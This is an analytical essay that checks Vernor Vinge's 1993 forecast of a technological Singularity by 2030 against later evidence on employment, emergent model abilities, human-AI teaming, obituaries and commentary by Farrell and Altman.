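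Ten years later IEEE Spectrum asked scientists and engineers about the Singularity, and most of the sceptics attacked the idea in general. The science writer John Horgan gave Vinge's date as a firm deadline, leaving out that Vinge had said only that he would be surprised if the event fell outside his range. Horgan did this in a passage about people uploading their minds into computers, which Vinge had not dated.

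In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked the reasoning behind such dates, arguing that technological progress had not accelerated. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during those years. His own lifetime since 1956, he wrote, had brought mainly computers and reproductive technologies such as the contraceptive pill.

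He also argued that even if progress had accelerated, nobody could assume the trend would continue. Moore's Law had held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Engineers expected it to reach physical limits, but enthusiasts extended it indefinitely and applied it to biology and the brain. His example was the brain-computer interface, with which people could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. Some expected it to match speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that users had to concentrate so hard on sending each bit that the speed could not keep rising without a much better understanding of the brain.

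The interfaces have since improved. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a paralysed woman with implanted electrodes could produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The 2020 date was wrong, but the limit Nordmann thought critical was not permanent.

Nordmann's first argument does little to weaken Vinge's forecast, which depends on the creation of a greater intelligence and could come true even after a century of slow progress. That argument also depends on which inventions one chooses to count as important. His second argument is much more serious, because Vinge had based his date almost entirely on the hardware trend.

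Vinge largely accepted it. He agreed that using trends for outright forecasting invited embarrassment, and claimed only that two trends raised the possibility of a Singularity: life's very long tendency towards greater complexity, and the growth of computing power, which he expected to continue as long as software could use it and customers kept paying. This is a reasonable defence of the possibility, but it doesn't support the date of 2030, which he stood by in the same essay.

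Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, disagreed about the date. He thought people were machines and would eventually build truly intelligent ones, but he strongly suspected that this would not happen before 2030. He expected change to come gradually instead of in a single event. A general intelligence would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and reaching all four might take ten years or a hundred. Brooks also suggested that computation might be the wrong way to understand the brain. Vinge granted that a profound mistake about the nature of thought could be fatal to his idea, but replied that the relevant research went well beyond formal computation.

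The magazine also collected short opinions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that the Singularity would come in the next couple of centuries. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in it, and compared it with the domed cities and jet packs of his childhood. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's Law is named, called himself a sceptic but said he did not know why. These opinions show how unusual Vinge's date was among prominent scientists, but they include few arguments for a later one.

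In an article for the same issue, Hanson predicted a change in the economy more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complained that this wording was too bold and that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" come. He had therefore come to share much of Vinge's conclusion about the scale of the change, without accepting Vinge's argument for its speed.

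Vinge still thought that the transition might take only hours. In a passage reprinted by Gizmodo, he based this on the rise of humans among the animals and on malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003. Slammer was a finished program that didn't improve itself as it spread, so it is weak evidence that a mind could become superhuman at that speed.

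### Which route he expected to lead

Vinge's favourite route to superhuman intelligence changed more than his date did. In 1993 he thought intelligence amplification much easier than building a separate machine mind. By 1998 he favoured networks of small devices. In 2008 he called this route "Digital Gaia", in which processors embedded in everyday objects become so numerous and well connected that together they amount to a superhuman being. He added it to the four routes in his 1993 essay and expected some combination of the five.

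In the 2009 interview, Vinge said that networked embedded systems were "going like gangbusters" while pure AI had "been in eclipse", but that the coming decade's supercomputers might produce some interesting surprises in AI. A surprise came in 2012 from cheaper hardware, when a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games won the image-recognition contest.

In July 2010, Vinge told AI researchers that Digital Gaia was "a clearcut, credible path". Embedded devices have since multiplied as he expected, but no one has made a strong case that they form an intelligence. He was also more hopeful about AI research than he had been nine months earlier. He told the researchers that the next few years would be profoundly interesting for self-driving cars and machine translation, and that they would either achieve everything the optimists had hoped for or learn a great deal from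 the problems that remained. Translation was a good choice, because in 2017 Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to translate text.

Vinge could change his mind about the route without changing the date because he thought the number of routes was one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity. Hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on them, many without knowing it. If each of four routes has a 30 per cent chance of success by 2030, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. If all four succeed or fail together because they face the same obstacle, the chance is only 30 per cent.

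The true figure is between these two, and probably not close to the higher one. By Vinge's account, the routes depend directly or indirectly on better hardware, and a failure to manage complex software would hinder most of them. Medical improvement of the brain is the most independent route, but it has made the least progress.

In a 2018 interview he listed the same routes except the medical one. He said people had put a lot of serious thought into pure AI, but did not say which route he expected to succeed first. Two months after the interview appeared online, OpenAI released the first of its GPT language models.

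## The early signs he listed, checked against the language-model years

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed signs he expected as the Singularity approached. Critics of thinking machines would continue to get "good press" for a while. Writers and artists would run into a problem that already troubled science fiction authors. Automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, and even the most radical ideas would quickly become commonplace. The breakthrough would probably surprise the people who made it. He also expected intelligence amplification (IA) to be "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI.

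Vinge gave no date or measure for any of these signs. For two centuries before he wrote, machines had been replacing workers and news had been travelling faster, and both trends could continue without a Singularity. A sign is good evidence only if it would be unlikely when no superhuman intelligence is coming. Of his signs, mass technological unemployment comes closest to meeting that standard.

### Jobs

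Vinge wrote that predictions of technological unemployment would "finally come true". He said "finally" because people had repeated the warning many times since the economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term in 1930. He noted that computer-aided design and symbolic mathematics programs already spared people most low-level drudgery, and he expected a steadily smaller and more elite part of humanity to do the truly productive work. In the 2008 magazine report that Zorpette and Horgan opened, he borrowed an image from Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only humans can do are land and automation is a rising sea. The land had once been a continent but was an archipelago by the late 1990s, and Vinge asked whether any of the islands was safe.

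The overall American figures for 2026 show no sign of mass unemployment. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to CBS News' *Employers added 165,000 jobs in October as labor market shows strength* (2026), and the unemployment rate was 4.1 per cent. WSOC-TV's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters expected the same rate for November. Weekly new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000, the lowest since May 1969, according to ETV Bharat's *US Unemployment Claims Tumble To 181,000, Lowest Since 1969* (2026), though one economist warned that the Thanksgiving holiday distorts the weekly count.

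So far, AI may have raised total employment. WSOC-TV links part of the year's hiring to the construction of data centres. Companies were spending on that construction at a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Factories added 101,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 and construction firms added 95,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Vinge did not expect these kinds of jobs to survive longest, and some of them will end when the construction does.

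One contrary figure comes from Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), which reports that American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 59 per cent above the November average for 2015 to 2025. But companies announce cuts for many reasons and don't always carry them out, and the benefit claims suggest that few people were losing their jobs.

### Young workers

The best evidence for Vinge's claim concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment in each group for workers of different ages.

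Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of the exposed young workers was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

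Firms opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, and changed base pay little. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, similarly reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people use AI to help them work, especially for experienced staff.

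Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before language models were widely used, and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their sample also overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs compared with the economy as a whole.

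Two other studies found less. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to see whether 2026 graduates had trouble finding work. They compared summers only with other summers, because unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) gives the rates for graduates aged 22 to 25 as 6.3 per cent in 2022, 7.8 per cent in 2024 and 7.3 per cent in 2026. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added almost two points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant rise in 2026.

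These findings are compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an occupation exposed to AI but is not unemployed. A household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate effect. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough employers used AI for any effect on graduates to show, and they warn that later classes may fare worse.

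A more direct challenge came from Lambert and Schindler (2026), who think in *The Broken Ladder* that many researchers have mistaken the effect of remote work for the effect of AI. The two are hard to separate because they affect much the same jobs, with software developers and management consultants near the top for both and electricians and janitors near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Tested separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they were tested together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

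Their explanation is that juniors need supervision and learn by working near experienced people, which is harder when everyone is at home. They also found that firms which offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. According to Fortune (2026), Federal Reserve researchers estimate that remote work could explain as much as 64 per cent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. The economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

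Deming's point about timing is evidence against blaming AI for the whole decline. The remote-work explanation also has a problem, because the Stanford gap kept widening until June 2026, long after the pandemic, and persisted when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work. Lambert and Schindler have no data after 2025 and say they do not rule out strong effects of AI. Remote work probably accounts for much of the early decline in junior hiring, and AI for a growing but unknown part of the later decline.

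Vinge was therefore partly right about higher-level jobs. Automation now threatens software development and marketing more than carpentry. Within the threatened professions, experienced workers are doing better than beginners, which loosely resembles his picture of a shrinking elite. But the true technological unemployment he expected has not arrived. That is only weak evidence against his date, since he placed such unemployment "in the coming of the Singularity". If machines went from useful to superhuman within weeks, unemployment might give almost no warning of the change.

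### Writers and artists

Vinge's sign about creative work mainly concerned the difficulty of imagining the future, rather than pay. Science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had found "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not describe a world run by minds greater than their own. Comic-book writers had told him they worried about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. He expected other creative people to face the same difficulty. Nobody seems to have measured whether artists find the future harder to imagine than they did in 1993, so the sign remains untested as he stated it.

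The pressure on creative people's incomes did come early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online freelance platform, where writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other researchers found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 26 per cent of illustrators and 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The freelance figures are more reliable, because members chose whether to answer the survey and those who had lost work had more reason to do so.

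Science fiction magazines were among the first publications harmed by chatbots. In February 2023 *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions because hundreds of people had sent stories written by chatbots. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days that year and won limits on how studios could use AI. These events fit Vinge's prediction that creative workers would notice AI's effects early, but the workers faced competition from mediocre machines, which he had not described.

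### The critics' press and the spread of ideas

Vinge expected "general critics of machine sapience" to keep getting good press because computers were still weaker than brains. The 2008 report supports this on a small scale. Of the ten scientists and executives whose short opinions it collected, I count five as sceptics of a Singularity, three as sympathetic and two as neither.

By contrast, in a larger study published in 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed thirty years of *New York Times* articles and found that coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. They measured attitudes to AI in general, though, and someone can be optimistic about useful software while doubting that it will ever think. Nobody appears to have measured how the press treats the doubters.

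Vinge predicted that sceptics would do well "for a while yet" because computers were still less powerful than the brain, but the sceptics remained popular after that had changed. By most estimates, the largest computers matched the brain's processing power between 2002 and 2018. Yet the American Dialect Society's AI-related word of the year for 2023 was "stochastic parrot", a dismissive name for language models that the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues coined in 2021. Vinge's prediction was right, but it could hardly have failed because he gave no end date.

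There is better evidence that ideas spread faster. In 2019 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported that a popular hashtag stayed among Twitter's top fifty for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They also found that popular topics rose and fell faster in cinema ticket sales, internet searches and a century of books. They found no such change in scientific papers or Wikipedia, which are probably closer to the kind of idea Vinge had in mind.

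It is harder to test whether radical ideas have become commonplace, since nobody keeps a list of ideas that were radical in 1993. The closest measure concerns one of Vinge's own predictions, that machines would replace workers. Fortune (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 81 per cent of Generation Z (born roughly 1997 to 2012) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and a Gallup survey in which enthusiasm for AI among young Americans fell from 36 to 27 per cent in a year. But the fear of losing work to machines is much older than Vinge's essay, so its prevalence does not show that a radical idea has become ordinary.

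### Whether the makers were surprised

The surprised researchers in Vinge's essay protest that "all our previous models were catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". The scene combines the claims that the makers would not see the breakthrough coming and that earlier systems would show almost no sign of intelligence.

Developers can predict some of what a larger model will do, which casts some doubt on the first claim. The scaling laws of 2020 showed that a model's error in predicting text follows a smooth curve. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, but that some abilities remained hard to predict.

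In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. Arithmetic was one of their examples. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, and accuracy then jumped at 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. If superhuman abilities appeared in the same way, Vinge's scenario of surprised researchers would be quite realistic.

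Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is p, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
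|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

The ability in the left column improves steadily, but the score in the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its scores improved smoothly. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough.

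This weakens the case for sudden leaps inside the models, but a model that improves steadily can still become useful quite suddenly, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Researchers can see the change coming only if they know which partial-credit score to watch. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues restored part of Wei's claim in 2024, when they reported that some abilities stayed at the level of chance until a model's prediction error fell below a threshold, even when measured with smooth scores.

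The closest match to Vinge's scene happened on a tiny scale. Researchers at OpenAI were training small networks to do simple arithmetic, and the networks seemed only to memorise the examples. *MIT Technology Review* later reported that two of the researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours and returned to find that the networks could solve sums that were not among the examples. The team published the effect in 2022 under the name "grokking".

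A more famous case is less convincing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it was training by trial and error had begun to stop and reconsider its reasoning, which the company called an "aha moment" for the researchers as well as the model. But another group soon found the same kind of self-checking in several models that had not yet had such training, so the training had probably strengthened an existing behavior.

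The second half of Vinge's scene has held up less well. In May 2023 Willison (2023) published a remark that Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, made after looking at ChatGPT's answers to a set of questions. Knuth observed that novelists had written for decades about superintelligent machines, but that as far as he knew none had realised that machines that are "0.01% intelligent", and that millions of people can use at almost no cost, would almost surely come first.

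Knuth's claim is a little too strong. The talkative doors in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979) are cheap, weakly intelligent machines, though they don't lead up to a superintelligence. But the claim fits Vinge's essay well, where the parenthesis about catatonic models includes no stage between a useless program and an awakened one. His novel *Rainbows End* (2006), set around 2025, has wearable computers everywhere, but its characters get most of their help from search tools and other people.

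In reality, language models were neither catatonic nor superhuman for several years. This makes it less likely that the first superhuman machine will follow directly from a useless one, and gives its makers more chances to notice what is coming, though the final step could still be large. ChatGPT's popularity was what surprised OpenAI most, since the company had released it as a research preview and its underlying technology was not new.

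### People working with machines

Vinge suggested several projects to advance intelligence amplification (IA), and most have since become ordinary products, including mobile network access and shared databases for teams. He also wanted decision-support programs that take guidance from the user as well as giving it, which is a fair description of a modern chatbot.

His most testable suggestion was to let teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov tried this in June 1998 in a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead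 of teams that included grandmasters.

For some years, human-computer teams could beat both the best humans and the best programs, as Vinge had hoped. They lost that advantage as chess programs became so strong that a human partner had little to add. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly all games now end in draws. This may be because chess is a draw when both sides play well, but it also leaves the human no room to make a difference.

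Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT found the same pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large difference, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by about 0.23. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, such as spotting fake reviews, while tasks where people created something showed more promise.

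In these experiments, adding AI helped where people were better at the task, but adding people made the result worse where the AI was better, probably because they couldn't tell when to trust it and overruled good answers. If this holds generally, IA gets harder to justify as AI improves, because the machine will do better alone in more and more tasks. But the experiments mostly used older, narrower systems, and few of them covered creative work or long projects.

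Newer experiments have had mixed results. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave fifty doctors written medical cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals using AI produced product ideas as good as those of two-person teams without it. This shows that AI helped people, but the researchers did not test AI on its own, so it is unclear whether people improved on what AI could do alone.

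Programming shows how quickly such findings go out of date. METR reported in July 2025 that sixteen experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026 METR said that its follow-up pointed towards a speed-up, but that it could no longer measure the effect well because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun in eleven days by directing dozens of model instances, which is closer to what Vinge meant by amplification than any of these experiments.

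Even there, the model wrote the code, while Sumner planned, checked and corrected. The gains of recent years have come mostly from better AI, while the methods for connecting people to it have changed much less. Vinge allowed for some of this when he wrote that advances in AI would often have uses in IA. But he thought IA was the easier route, and so far people have become more capable mainly by using AI that others built.

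## How others have judged the forecast since 2023

Vinge's abstract predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, just over two weeks before the thirtieth anniversary of his talk. Eight days later, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be considered an early, incomplete version of a general intelligence. But they found the model close to human level on many tasks, which is well short of superhuman.

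### Two verdicts on one quotation

Writers who looked back at the abstract disagreed about whether its forecast had come true. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* (2023) begins with Vinge's prediction and says that the idea of a machine matching or surpassing people no longer belongs only to "speculators and authors". This is a judgement about the idea's reputation. Researchers and investors had begun to take it seriously, but they could have done so whether or not anyone was close to building such a machine.

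The magazine went further a year later. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* said his visions had arguably come true "almost to the exact year". It cited the rapid recent progress of AI companies as evidence for his prediction that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023. The obituary also concedes that many critics have argued, often convincingly, that true general intelligence is still out of reach or even impossible, which would mean that nobody had the means in 2023.

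The obituary gets around this by also crediting Vinge with the other outcome. He had written that without superhuman intelligence people would get a glut of technical riches, and Popular Science says humanity is already contending with one. Giving him credit whether or not superhuman intelligence arrives does not test the forecast.

*Vernor Vinge*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of mistaken AI predictions, reaches the opposite verdict from the same quotation. The compiler gives 2023 as the predicted arrival and marks the case as closed because the year passed without superhuman intelligence or the end of the human era.

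The second reason is fair, since the abstract placed the end of the human era "shortly after" people had the means to create superhuman intelligence. The first reason doesn't match the quotation. The compiler scored Vinge's claim that people would create a greater intelligence within thirty years, but quoted a different sentence. The scored claim is in the body of the essay, and the compiler left out the lines that follow it, where Vinge says he would be surprised if this happened after 2030.

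The archive treats other forecasters differently. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, also named a year when he would be surprised, and Boys Who Cried AI used it as his deadline. For Eliezer Yudkowsky, who forecast a self-improving "seed AI", the compiler waited until both his most likely date and his latest date had passed.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Likeliest date | Latest date | Date the archive scored |
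|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2008 or 2010 | 2020 | 2010 and 2020 |
| Hawkins | 2005 | none given | surprised if after 2020 | 2020 |
| Vinge | 1993 | by 2023 | surprised if after 2030 | 2023 only |

Under the rule the compiler applied to Hawkins, Vinge's forecast stays open until the end of 2030. His supporters can't count it as correct just because it is still open.

### The obituaries

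Vinge died on 20 March 2024, almost a year after the abstract's thirty years had run out and nearly seven years before the end of his 2005–2030 window. Few people who wrote about him mentioned either fact.

Several obituaries got the history slightly wrong. *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), in *Locus*, science fiction's leading trade magazine, credits the 1993 paper with introducing the concept of the singularity, although Vinge had published it in *Omni* ten years earlier. In an interview recorded in March 2008, which the technology entrepreneur David Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge recalled using the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University in 1982.

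Ars Technica's obituary summarised the concept as the idea that AI will "soon" become superintelligent, although Vinge had given calendar years to avoid words like "soon".

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association's *In Memoriam* (2024) describes the Singularity as a point after which people could not turn back from the decisions of the intelligences they had created. This changes the meaning Vinge gave it, which was a loss of understanding, when people's models of the world would stop working. The association's version has some basis in his essay, where he wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". But people can lose control of something they understand, such as an avalanche, and that would not be a Singularity by his definition.

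In tributes to Vinge, the novelist David Brin praised his "tales of plausible tomorrows" and the breadth of his knowledge. Max More quoted the dates from the 1997 interview without giving an opinion on them, but cautioned that the Singularity is several related concepts.

Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who had worked with Vinge on an electronic edition of one of his novels, came closest to Vinge's own definition of the singularity. In 4brad's *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024* (2024), he explained the term as a metaphor for a break in understanding, because people lack the mental tools to grasp even the issues that much better thinkers would face. He wrote that Vinge "won't see any singularity that comes", so he evidently thought none had come by March 2024 but left open whether one would.

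The economics writer Noah Smith made the largest claim for Vinge's influence, writing in Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* that the essays of 1983 and 1993 contain basically all the concepts that AI engineers and their critics still argue about. This is partly true. In 1993 Vinge discussed whether anyone could confine a superhuman machine, whether built-in rules could make it safe, and whether competition would defeat any ban. But he did not foresee years of argument over machines that were useful without being superhuman.

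Smith credits von Neumann with the idea of machines that build better versions of themselves, but the idea was I. J. Good's. He writes that Vinge believed the Singularity was real and imminent, but does not consider whether it was. He ends by saying that many of Vinge's visions "have yet to be born". Of these writers, only the one at Popular Science judged the date.

The retrospectives were more willing to judge *Rainbows End*, Vinge's novel about life around 2025. Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) credits the novel with predicting small payments for casual work, widely available wireless broadband, and hackers who track people through their devices. It lists augmented reality goggles in everyday use, driverless cars and a cure for Alzheimer's disease as still to come. The blog was too strict about the cars, since Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without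 drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had come to a similar view nine years earlier. In *Revisiting Vernor Vinge´s “predictions” for 2025* (2015), he thought that the casual work and the loss of privacy were well on their way but that augmented reality was still far off.

Smith also calls the novel's artificial mind, which emerges from the internet, an interesting anticipation of language models. The resemblance is loose, because companies deliberately trained language models on text collected from the internet, whereas in Vinge's network route the network itself becomes intelligent. The novel is weak evidence about 2030 in any case, because Vinge could have imagined the devices of 2025 accurately and still been wrong about superhuman intelligence five years later.

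### Vinge's Fork

The political scientist Henry Farrell was more interested in how the forecast had affected the people who believed it. In December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, Farrell argued in *The Economist* that both sides of Silicon Valley's dispute over AI trace back to the 1993 essay. One side fears that uncontrollable AI will crush human civilisation, while the other hopes that people enhanced by AI will flourish and spread through the cosmos. In an essay for his newsletter Programmable Mutter, published some weeks after Vinge's death, Farrell called the choice between these two futures "Vinge's Fork".

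Some of Vinge's influence is easy to trace. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the hopeful version, credited him with key early insights. Yudkowsky, the best-known voice of the fearful version, gave the name "Vingean uncertainty" to the difficulty of predicting an agent smarter than oneself. For example, a chess player cannot predict each move of a much stronger program, because a player who could would play as well as the program, but can easily predict that the program will win.

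In *RIP Vernor Vinge*, Liptak quotes the literary scholar Gerry Canavan, who wrote that Vinge's concept has "tremendous currency" among tech capitalists such as Kurzweil, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk.

Farrell's fork fits the essay less well. Its two sides resemble Vinge's two main routes, a separate machine mind and intelligence amplification, but Vinge thought the human era would end by either route and did not treat one as the danger and the other as the remedy. He also pointed out that millions of years of evolution make people see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human.

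Farrell's later essay weakens his earlier claim about the hopeful side. In it, he traces effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, to the philosopher Nick Land, who welcomed a "technocapital singularity" in which markets and technology tear up the human world and remake it. Farrell then follows these ideas from Land to the investor Marc Andreessen, who presented a milder version to the public as "techno-optimism".

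None of these steps depends on Vinge. Farrell sees a forerunner of Land's vision in a 1975 essay by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. Pournelle had heard Stephen Hawking lecture on black holes and came to think that a singularity might release anything into the universe, beyond the reach of reason.

Farrell also considers much older ideas, and concludes that the future people now imagine is "only superficially" Vinge's. The eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico held that people can understand history because they made it. In Kafka's stories, people are caught in systems that other people built but that are too large and complex to understand. Farrell thinks that the rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky, have inherited Vico's hope. They assume that a superhuman machine will reason its way towards goals that people can comprehend, so they try to predict it with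 game theory and probability. He thinks the accelerationists have accepted a world like Kafka's and learned to celebrate it.

Vinge is hard to place in this scheme because he is the ancestor of both camps. His central claim was that people could not understand a world run by greater minds, which puts him nearer to Kafka. On this reading, the rationalists took the forecast from him but rejected his reason for calling it a Singularity. With his chess example, Yudkowsky tries to recover some of the foresight that Vinge thought impossible.

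In November 2023 Willison quoted a different account of where these ideas came from, by the novelist Charles Stross. Stross blames technology billionaires for reading the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and mistaking "a dystopia for a road map". Many critics consider Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) the founding work of cyberpunk, so this account gives Vinge some indirect influence, but not through his 1993 essay.

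The idea of the Singularity would probably have spread without Vinge. He told Orban that when he explained it to Hans Moravec in 1982, Moravec "already knew all this". Popular Science quotes the novelist John Scalzi as saying the idea is now so common that it feels as if it "just existed ambiently". Scalzi meant this as praise, but it also means that people can share Vinge's beliefs without having got them from him. Farrell's case is therefore good for Yudkowsky and Kurzweil but weak for the accelerationists.

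If Farrell is even partly right, the forecast may have influenced its own outcome, as Nordmann said Moore's Law had. People who grew up believing that superhuman intelligence was due by 2030 might found companies to build it and persuade investors to fund them. Vinge would have doubted that his essay made much difference, since he thought competition would drive the work regardless of what people believed.

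Farrell comes closest to assessing the date when he bets that both sides are "wildly misleading". He thinks AI systems have no will and are unlikely to have one soon, and he compares them with markets and bureaucracies, which people live among and try to moderate without fully understanding them. Vinge's forecast does not depend on machines having a will or consciousness, so it could still come true even if Farrell is right on these points.

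### Claims that it has begun

In 2015 Lemire remarked that the Singularity was so ill-defined that people could say they were already going through it. Several people who run AI companies have since said something similar. On 4 January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side". He said it might refer to the idea that the world is a simulation, or to the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens.

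Altman was less ambiguous in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he published that June. It opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." As evidence, he wrote that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways and greatly increased what their users could do. He added that scientists reported being more productive and that AI was helping researchers build better AI. He called this use of AI to improve AI a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, but conceded that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided.

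Vinge also used the image of an event horizon, but to make a different point. Nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon, because no light escapes from beyond it. Vinge told Orban that he was more convinced than most people that nobody could see past the Singularity. Altman announced that the horizon was behind us, then predicted systems with original insights in 2026, useful robots in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. If he can see that far ahead, he has not crossed the horizon Vinge meant. He seems to mean that the process can no longer be stopped, which is close to the writers' association's point of no return.

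Altman's account is much closer to an objection that Moravec made in 1982. According to Vinge, Moravec agreed with him on everything except the word "singularity", because Moravec thought the transition would be smooth and intelligible to anyone taking part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. Altman likewise describes one smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In 2008 Vinge conceded that his claim about unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter along the way. Unlike Moravec, Altman kept the word "singularity", but he called it "gentle".

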